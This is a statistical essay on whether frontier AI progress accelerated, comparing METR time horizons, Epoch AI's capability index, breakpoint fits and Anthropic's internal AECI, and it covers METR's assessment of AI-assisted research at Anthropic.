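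If the number of contenders stays the same, this bias raises the whole line without changing its slope. If the number grows from three to ten within a year, the record rises by an extra 1.2 points, so a rate of 14.2 points a year would appear as 15.4. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models share part of their error. A lucky record is also harder to beat, so an apparent stall can follow the apparent jump.

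Changes in release timing can also create an apparent speed-up. More frequent releases lift a day-by-day series for a while, and shortening the delay between finishing a model and releasing it has a similar effect on a trend plotted by release date. If companies cut that delay from six months to three over a year, the models released that year will cover 15 months of progress. The measured rate will be 25% too high until the delay stops shrinking.

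Testers also choose which models to measure. METR warns that its chart is not a complete list of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In May 2026, for example, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If a skipped model would have set a record, the chart shows a longer gap before the next record, which then looks like a bigger jump.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. Some results come from developers, who may publish only their best. Epoch AI limits this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. If a new model's early results come mostly from its developer, its score may still start too high and fall as other results are added.

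### Are equal steps equally large?

Even if every score is accurate and every model is on the chart, a steeper line may not mean that progress has sped up. That conclusion assumes that equal distances on the vertical axis are equal gains in ability. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* raises this objection by comparing horizons with the share of tasks solved. On the original tasks, o3 scored about 66% and had a horizon of 94 minutes, GPT-5 scored about 70% and had a horizon of 138 minutes, and Opus 4.5 scored about 75% and had a horizon of 289 minutes. The table gives the pace of progress on three scales.

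| Scale | o3 to GPT-5, per year | GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 13 percentage points | 17 percentage points | 1.3 |
| Doublings of the horizon | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Hours of horizon | 2.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

All three rows describe the same results. Stretching the axis can make any steadily rising series look straight, accelerating or slowing, but it can't change the order of the models or the date when one first passed a given mark.

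The measured pace also depends on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human workers. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

The ECI has the same weakness, although it is less visible. Epoch AI treats the index's scale as linear, so a steeper line indicates faster progress. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. On any given benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% then counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Changing the curve seems unlikely to turn a large acceleration into a steady trend, but it could easily alter a slope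 ratio near 1.

A bend could also appear in the trend where models move from one set of tasks to another. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the original suite combined 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours and 7 long research tasks. Longer tasks often require many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its success rate rises from 90% to 95% on a ten-step task, but from 37% to 61% on a hundred-step task. Steady improvement in reliability per step could therefore look like a speed-up once models reach the long tasks.

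The evidence for such a distortion in METR's data is mixed. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which makes the jump from 3 minutes to 30 easy. But when they plotted ability directly, the points almost matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996), because METR's fit uses every task and smooths over this range. The range therefore can't explain much of any bend in METR's chart. The comparison can't settle whether the tasks measure ability fairly, since both versions use the same tasks.

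A prediction on a fixed scale can be right or wrong even if nobody knows how the scale relates to ability, which gives forecasters a practical answer to the scale objection. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If that estimate is right, it was more than five months ahead of the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

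The result is informative whether or not 12 hours represents more than twice the ability of 5 hours, because a trend that had held for years predicted a later date. But this reasoning holds only if the scale is fixed, and METR changed its suite two weeks after Cotra's forecast. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was also barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. A forecast about a saturated test is hard to score, so it should name the version of the test and say how it will be scored if the result is too imprecise.

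### When two indices agree

A speed-up that appears in both the ECI and the time horizon is more convincing than one that appears in only one of them, but less convincing than it would be if the two indices' errors were independent. Suppose each index has a 10% chance of showing a speed-up when there isn't one. If their errors were independent, both would show a false speed-up 1% of the time. If half of each index's false alarms came from a cause that affected both, this would happen about 5% of the time.

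Many things could affect both indices at once. Both measure the same companies' models and rely heavily on problems that a computer can grade. As Kwa's note for METR points out, companies can also train on such problems, so it is hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate performance in real work. If companies shift their training toward programming and mathematics, scores in both indices can rise faster while other abilities improve at the old pace. Test designers add to the effect. METR mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two, which favors the skills in which designers expect progress.

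Overlapping benchmarks are a more direct problem. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML, a separate set of machine-learning tasks, and finds a doubling time of about five months. A single curve fits its results well from June 2023 to February 2026. Because the tasks are different, this is useful support for METR's overall rate, but not for a change in it. The paper also relies on language models to estimate how long the tasks take humans. And since WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the ECI, the two would agree partly because they share results.

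A speed-up would be more convincing if it also appeared in tests with different tasks and graders, and in skills that companies aren't specifically training for. Kwa reports that in METR's comparison across fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the doubling time shortened at about the same date in fields with such different horizons, a quirk of the software tasks would be an unlikely explanation.

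## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A line fitted to the 2024 and 2025 models alone was steeper. If progress followed that line, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks about two and a half years sooner than under the trend since 2019.

The evidence for a faster rate was thin, since only seven leading models came out in those two years. In the full paper, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days on all the tasks (2.6 doublings a year), but about three months in an exploratory analysis without the shortest tasks (about 4 doublings a year). On a separate set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, it was even shorter,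 at around 70 days. But the people who estimated the lengths of those tasks probably underestimated how long the easiest ones take, which lowers the older models' horizons and makes the trend too steep.

A later version of the paper added o3, which was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If each model has a 0.6% chance of landing that far off the trend, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of twelve will. One high point is also not enough to tell a one-time jump from a change in slope. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the faster trend might be noise and called for a formal test of a change in 2024.

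### Breakpoints in April and October 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a single change in the slope of their capability scores and found one in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year on the index's original scale. That is a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration.

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran a similar search on 149 models from the previous four years, 17 of which had set records. It tried 5,000 dates, each time fitting two lines that had to meet at the breakpoint. The best-fitting date was April 8, 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an 85% increase that Epoch AI reported as 90%. For the time horizon, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

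Two lines had a BIC 3.4 points lower than one line. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, two lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. It also resampled the whole set of models, which gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

The published scores imply an F statistic of about 10 for the bend. If errors were independent and the date had been fixed in advance, chance would produce a value at least that high 0.7% of the time. Counting the date as one more fitted coefficient, to allow roughly for the search, raises this to about 3%. The evidence is much weaker if shocks persist fully, because the test then compares average gains before and after the bend. Scores rose by an average of 10.1 points a year up to Claude 3 Opus and 15.9 afterward, a difference of 5.8 with a standard error of about 5.

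The old rate is also poorly measured. Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint, and the first four came within 97 days, from Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The record rose 14.6 points in those 97 days, then only 4 points a year until Claude 3 Opus. The early scores are also very uncertain, with a 90% interval for Gopher from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't change its conclusions substantially.

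### Eight curves and four metrics

A search for one bend can't show whether some other shape would fit better. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight:

| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | Changes once, if BIC favors a break |
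| Line plus a logarithmic term | Increases slowly |
| Quadratic | Increases by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Increases at a rate set by the fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Increases by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

It fitted them to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices of its own, one combining several mathematics benchmarks and the other using the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. The first used record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available each day, and the fourth filled in the days between records along a straight line, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

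Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts for the following six months on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. In the leave-one-out check, however, several accelerating curves did about as well on each metric, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

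WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope could easily go undetected.

The three positive results are not fully independent. All three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The ECI and the time horizon could also share a measurement artefact, as Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). Cross-validation also can't correct for hindsight in choosing the curves. Epoch AI already knew about the 2024 bend and about reasoning models when it decided to try splitting by type.

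### Sorting models by type

Epoch AI's September 2026 update used the same split between reasoning models and other models. The record score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 points a year for the others.

Sorting models by type lets us compare models released at about the same time, which searching for the date of a speedup does not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model released on December 11, 2024, scored 135.2. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released six days later, scored 142.7. A search for a date would use only o1, because Gemini didn't set an overall record.

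The Chinese company DeepSeek provides an even closer comparison, because it built its reasoning model R1 on its earlier model V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 just 25 days later, in January 2025. At the non-reasoning rate, that 6.6-point gain would have taken about a year. The time horizon rose much less, from 18 minutes to 27, or about half a doubling. This is good evidence that training a model to reason produces a jump in its scores, but it doesn't show that later models will improve faster.

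Some models could be classified differently. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it names, and every later model as reasoning. But companies kept releasing models without long reasoning after that date, including xAI's Grok 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Adding those two to the non-reasoning records would raise the slope from 6.4 to 7.3 points a year.

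The starting point matters much more. Epoch AI begins the non-reasoning series with GPT-4, which it considers the first truly leading model in the standard data. The table shows the results for other starting points. The jump is the gap between the two lines on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The score for GPT-3.5 comes from the December 2025 version of the index.

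| First non-reasoning record | Slope, points a year | Jump, points | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

The jump is nearly the same in every row, but the slope ratio depends heavily on GPT-4. The nine non-reasoning records other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lie almost exactly on a line that rises 10.8 points a year. Either GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of the trend, which makes the later pace of non-reasoning models look slower than it was, or their progress really did speed up in early 2024. In the second case, progress would have accelerated before the first reasoning model came out.

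### Why the breakpoint comes so early

An independent reanalysis of METR's record-setting models, posted on a forum, also found an early breakpoint. The analyst fitted a line with one bend thousands of times, each time dropping a random 20% of the points. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and the middle half of the results fell between late February and early May. The 5th percentile was in January 2023, and the 95th was in mid-May 2024, four months before the first reasoning models.

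These percentiles make the date look more certain than it is, because any two subsets share most of their points and so tend to give similar results. For a simple average, the spread across subsets that each leave out 20% of the points is half the true standard error. A breakpoint behaves less regularly than an average, but its true range of uncertainty is probably also much wider than the range between these percentiles.

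A change in September 2024 could also produce a breakpoint in the spring. If progress jumps and speeds up at the same time, a fitted line that allows no jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level. On the ECI, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024 and is steeper by 7.8 points a year. If the reasoning line is extended backward, the two lines meet in early February 2024. Epoch AI's breakpoint of April 8 is between that date and the release of the first reasoning models.

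The long plateau after GPT-4 has a similar effect, since a bend fits best near the end of a flat stretch. METR's measurements are also weakest in that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's usual curve fits worst for models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Since tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, rapid growth in horizons through that range may reflect little improvement in ability.

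The time horizon data supports a later date if we compare only models further apart in time. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes in October 2024. The horizon therefore doubled 1.5 times a year, slightly below the long-run rate of 1.8. It then doubled at a rate of 3.0 times a year until November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. These rates are based on only three models, but they fit a speed-up in late 2024 better than one in spring.

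The early breakpoint is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause. The reanalysis also concluded, after fitting separate lines to the two types of model, that reasoning was probably responsible. The ECI is still consistent with a smaller speed-up earlier in the year.

### Could a smooth curve explain the same data?

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss raised the more basic objection that if a smooth curve fits as well as a bent one, there may be no particular date when the pace changed.

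Moss estimated each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss tried four curves for average ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points on a log-probability scale, and their Brier scores, the average squared error of the predicted success rates, were all about 0.067.

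The forecasts differed much more. The table gives the average predicted date, with 95% intervals, for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work. The S-curve almost never reached either horizon.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
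| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

Moss had used only the models in METR's newer dataset, which doesn't go back far enough to test for a break in the trend. A METR researcher replied that with the older data included, which start with GPT-2 in 2019, the best fits would probably be a straight line or a power law that accelerates slightly.

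Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. The scores were even closer, within about 3 points, but the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The scores may barely depend on the shape of the trend. Moss's method lets each AI model depart from the curve, and a model's results on many tasks determine its ability fairly well whichever curve is used. If the test leaves out one task result at a time, as is common, the other results will predict it almost equally well under any trend. Epoch AI's test, which predicts models that haven't come out yet, is a better way to compare trends.

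In a comment on the post, Korenblit, a data science student, reported fitting the curve that Moss had left out, a line with one break. Its slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 in early 2024. When Korenblit combined this line with a straight line to give the best predictions, the broken line received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". The slope ratio of 7.7 is far higher than any other estimate, probably because the plateau after GPT-4 left the earlier part of the line almost flat.

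The objection weakens the case for a sudden break more than the case for a faster pace. A quadratic fit also shows faster progress in 2025 than in 2023. Even Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, compared with METR's estimate of seven months for the period since 2019. Part of that gap comes from METR's change of tasks, but a constant rate across recent models doesn't imply a constant rate since 2019.

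### Possible causes

Companies used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train reasoning models than they had for earlier models. Reasoning models also wrote out long chains of working and used much more computation for each answer. These changes all happened within a few months, so their timing can't show which of them caused any speedup.

Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and mathematics, which suggests that reinforcement learning was the cause, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. But a computer can also grade WeirdML's tasks, and Epoch AI found no speed-up there. WeirdML allows few attempts and no tools, and Epoch AI's explanation is that training hasn't focused on working under those limits. A long series of scores in a field where answers are hard to check would better test whether reinforcement learning caused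 the speed-up, but Epoch AI had no such series.

Kwa and colleagues found a change in behavior that fits this explanation when they compared failed attempts by a late 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. Training that rewards finished tasks should discourage this repetition. The comparison is imperfect, since o1 failed on harder tasks, and half of its failures came from giving up too early.

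More computation per answer probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Kwa and colleagues gave models larger budgets, all of them did better at first, but most stopped improving well before reaching the budget limit. An older model therefore couldn't match a newer one just by running longer. It would also have needed training that made the extra computation useful.

### Did the faster pace last?

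Any of these causes could have produced a temporary catch-up. A company can scale up a new training method with little extra computation while the method is a small part of the total. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computation used to train a model, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes half, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. Kwa and colleagues warned in 2025 that the recent gains could be a one-time boost of this kind, although they thought such training was more likely to speed up the trend.

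*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) turns this idea into a model of progress with two parts, the ability of the base model and the contribution of reasoning. Together they can make progress look exponential for a while, even if each eventually levels off. On this view, the gains from reasoning might soon run out, and progress would then slow unless another breakthrough replaced them.

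Records up to June 2026 don't show a one-time jump from reasoning followed by a return to the earlier pace. If progress had jumped by about 5 points and then returned to 6.4 points a year, the trend would have reached about 148 by June 2026, but it reached 162. Even if progress after a jump had been 10.8 points a year, the highest rate in the table of starting points, the trend would have reached only 156.

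A quadratic curve fitted to the 13 reasoning records bends slightly upward, whereas a gradual slowdown would bend it downward. Its slope is 4.6 points a year higher in June 2026 than in September 2024. The 95% interval for this change, assuming independent errors, runs from a fall of 5 to a rise of 14. The records are therefore compatible with a modest slowdown, but not with a fall from 14 points a year back to 6.

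## Did progress speed up again in 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The system card, a technical report published with the model, charted Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. The AECI uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on the chart, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

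Anthropic fitted a change of slope at different dates. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

Both ratios come from nearly the same gain, but over different lengths of time. Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 cut the time to Mythos Preview from 134 days to 61. A line rising 28.8 points a year gains 10.6 points in 134 days, and a line rising 67.4 points a year gains 11.3 points in 61 days.

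The higher ratio is also less certain. If Mythos Preview had scored one point lower, the slope after Opus 4.6 would be 6 points a year lower, while the slope after Opus 4.5 would be only 2 or 3 points a year lower. Mythos Preview was clearly above the old trend with either breakpoint, since the new line ends 4.9 points above the old one with the break at Opus 4.6 and 8.6 points above it with the break at Opus 4.5. But a one-time jump of that size at Mythos Preview would fit the data about as well as a lasting change in slope. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

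### What each explanation predicted

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, and considered possible explanations. The score could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the ECI, so it might just have caught up. It might have trained the model with an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring future gains forward without speeding up later ones. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. Finally, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

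These explanations predict different things about the models that followed:

| Explanation | Anthropic's next models | Records on the public index |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Back on the old line | Old pace |
| Catching up | Fast until they reach the industry's record, then at the industry's pace | Old pace |
| Unusually large training run | A fixed distance above the old line, if equally large | At most a one-time jump |
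| AI-assisted research | Further and further above the old line | Faster, once Anthropic leads or others gain the same help |

Todd also suggested that models might be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make their scores on them climb ever faster. On a chart, this would look the same as a speed-up caused by AI-assisted research.

Todd found chance, catching up and a large training run the most plausible explanations. AI assistance seemed too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6, the model they had while developing Mythos Preview, made them about twice as productive, but Todd thought even Mythos Preview later made them only about 1.6 times as productive. Since research also needs computing power, that would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after interviewing the people responsible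 for the advances. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but withheld the details as too sensitive to publish.

The time horizon could not show whether progress had sped up again. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, based on its AECI score, but the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of the model to its chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

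The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on the old AECI trend line. This is evidence against the idea that all of Anthropic's models were now improving faster. It is only weak evidence about the effect of AI-assisted research, though, because work on Opus 4.7 must have been nearly finished before Mythos Preview could have contributed much to it.

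### The public index after April

Epoch AI's public index doesn't include Mythos Preview. An outside conversion from Anthropic's scale put the model at about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, so the model was at most a point or two ahead of the industry trend, even though it was far ahead of Anthropic's own. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic were catching up with the industry. But the conversion used Anthropic's scores, so it is not an independent measurement.

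The scores of Anthropic's released models allow a better test. The table compares them with Epoch AI's trend line, which is fitted to record-setting models from all companies.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 152.1 | −5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
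| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |

Anthropic's best score rose 15.6 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, or 22.4 points a year. Anthropic needed 9.8 of those points to keep pace with the industry's trend, and the other 5.7 closed its gap with the industry. Catching up alone could therefore make one company appear to be improving 1.6 times as fast as the industry, even if the industry's pace stayed the same.

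That comparison uses only two models, and the second was the best of the series. Fitting separate lines to all of Anthropic's own records gives a rise of 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 and 18.5 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, which is 1.4 times as fast. The standard error of the later slope is about 4.5 points a year, so we can't tell from these scores whether Anthropic's pace changed.

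The industry as a whole showed no sign of a speed-up during the summer. Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line in June, and no public model had beaten it by mid-August, when the line had risen to 164.5. The record was then 2 points, or about seven weeks, behind the line. A gap of that size between records is quite normal, but someone who looked only at recent months might have reported a slowdown.

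In late October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, slightly below the trend line, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 above it. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which was 6 points above the line and at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval (164.5 to 174.0). If the old trend had continued, a record would score that high about one time in 20. The comparison is approximate, because Epoch AI made the forecast from its September data and may have re-estimated the scale since then.

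The rise from 162.5 in June to 174 in November is about 27 points a year, almost twice the earlier rate. But this figure depends on two scores, each with a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the second prompted the calculation. Catching up can't put a company 6 points above the industry's trend, so if Fable 5.2's score holds up, something else must have contributed by the autumn.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

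Public indices leave out models that companies have built but not released. If a company holds back its best models, the public trend can stay the same while progress inside the company speeds up. Outsiders would see the change only when the company released a later model, and it would then look like a sudden jump.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to some of the missing models. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked from August 12 to October 29. The team saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on computing power and training, and Anthropic's analyses and forecasts, and interviewed staff.

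The main published estimate comes from AECI scores. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

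The 95% interval excludes a steady pace, but the range across methods almost includes one, so the choice of method adds a good deal of uncertainty that the interval leaves out. METR also warned that training aimed too closely at the benchmarks, or Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in earlier years, could have made the ratio too high. The second is the catching-up explanation again, since slow early progress lowers the rate that METR compared the new one with.

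The estimate still adds to what Anthropic reported in April. The lower of the two April ratios, 1.86, was almost the same as METR's, even though METR had another half-year of models. The higher ratio was a poor forecast. It implied a rate of 67.4 points a year, at which Anthropic's models would have gained another 34 points by October, more than two years of progress at the old rate. METR's breakpoint is close to the one at Opus 4.5 that Anthropic tried in April, so the later models are partly a new test of a date proposed before they existed. They would be a better test if METR had fitted them separately from Mythos Preview, the model that first suggested the change.

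Including the internal models changed the shape of the curve as well as its slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace afterward, but argues that this reading does not hold once the internal models are included. The estimated ratio also rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

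In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with public models only, with Opus models only and with other selections. A jump in level at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the scores quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69.

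A jump can therefore account for much of the lead, but probably not all of it. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year and progress ran at 1.9 times that rate from October 2025, models would be 14 points ahead of the old trend after a year. A slope ratio of 1.63 beginning with Mythos Preview would produce only about 5 of those points by October 2026, so a jump would have to supply the other 8 or 9. Anthropic's fit with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 implies a jump of about that size. The two accounts give similar results for the past but imply different future rates, about 29 points a year without the jump and 25 with it.

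Two of the results for internal models share dates with public models, and dprkay took them to be other versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add little independent information about the slope. The dates could also distort the comparison if METR plotted public models at release but internal models as soon as they were ready. If internal models skipped a two-month release delay, the newest results would sit about 2.6 points too high relative to the old line, nearly a fifth of the 14-point lead.

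The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't check the evidence METR relied on most. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information and redact anything that wasn't public. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also noted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The judgment of people who saw the data deserves some weight, but nobody else can test how much it would change under different assumptions, the way dprkay did with the public chart.

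### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but considered this figure very uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR thought other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

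It did rule out larger training runs as the explanation for the change in pace, because the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outside estimates of its training compute had usually been too high. That makes it unlikely that larger training runs alone caused a year-long speed-up. Mythos Preview could still be an exception, and a single large run remains a reasonable explanation for a jump in April.

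Computing power for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company doubles research compute to match, progress doubles. The extra labor alone contributes only a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute 44% to AI itself, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half. This assumes that Anthropic did scale up research compute in proportion. The extra compute might also have been worth buying only because AI could use it, in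 which case whether to attribute its effect to AI is partly a matter of definition.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the doubled pace to estimate how much AI has sped up researchers' work. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on algorithms, so if algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must have improved two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, and researchers would have needed to work four to nine times as fast. Improvements also get harder to find over time, so Cotra suggests a present speed-up of about ten times. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

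This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, and the staff figures came from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR gave the polls limited weight because respondents had put little thought into their answers.

Staff surveys have had this problem all year. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the survey results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. In one of its studies, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. For Mythos Preview, staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity, which Anthropic calculated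 would less than double the overall pace of progress. Repeating the same questions with the same people might show a trend even if everyone exaggerated, but AI is taking over parts of their jobs, and a survey can't easily separate an increase in speed from a change in the work itself.

### A measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks

Kaplan's paper was a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss avoids several problems with benchmark indices. It has no list of tasks for companies to practice on, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage.

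But loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterward. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's comparisons:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A chart of loss would have shown almost none of the change that reasoning models brought in 2024. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher, equal to a year of progress at Anthropic's old rate. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its updated version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

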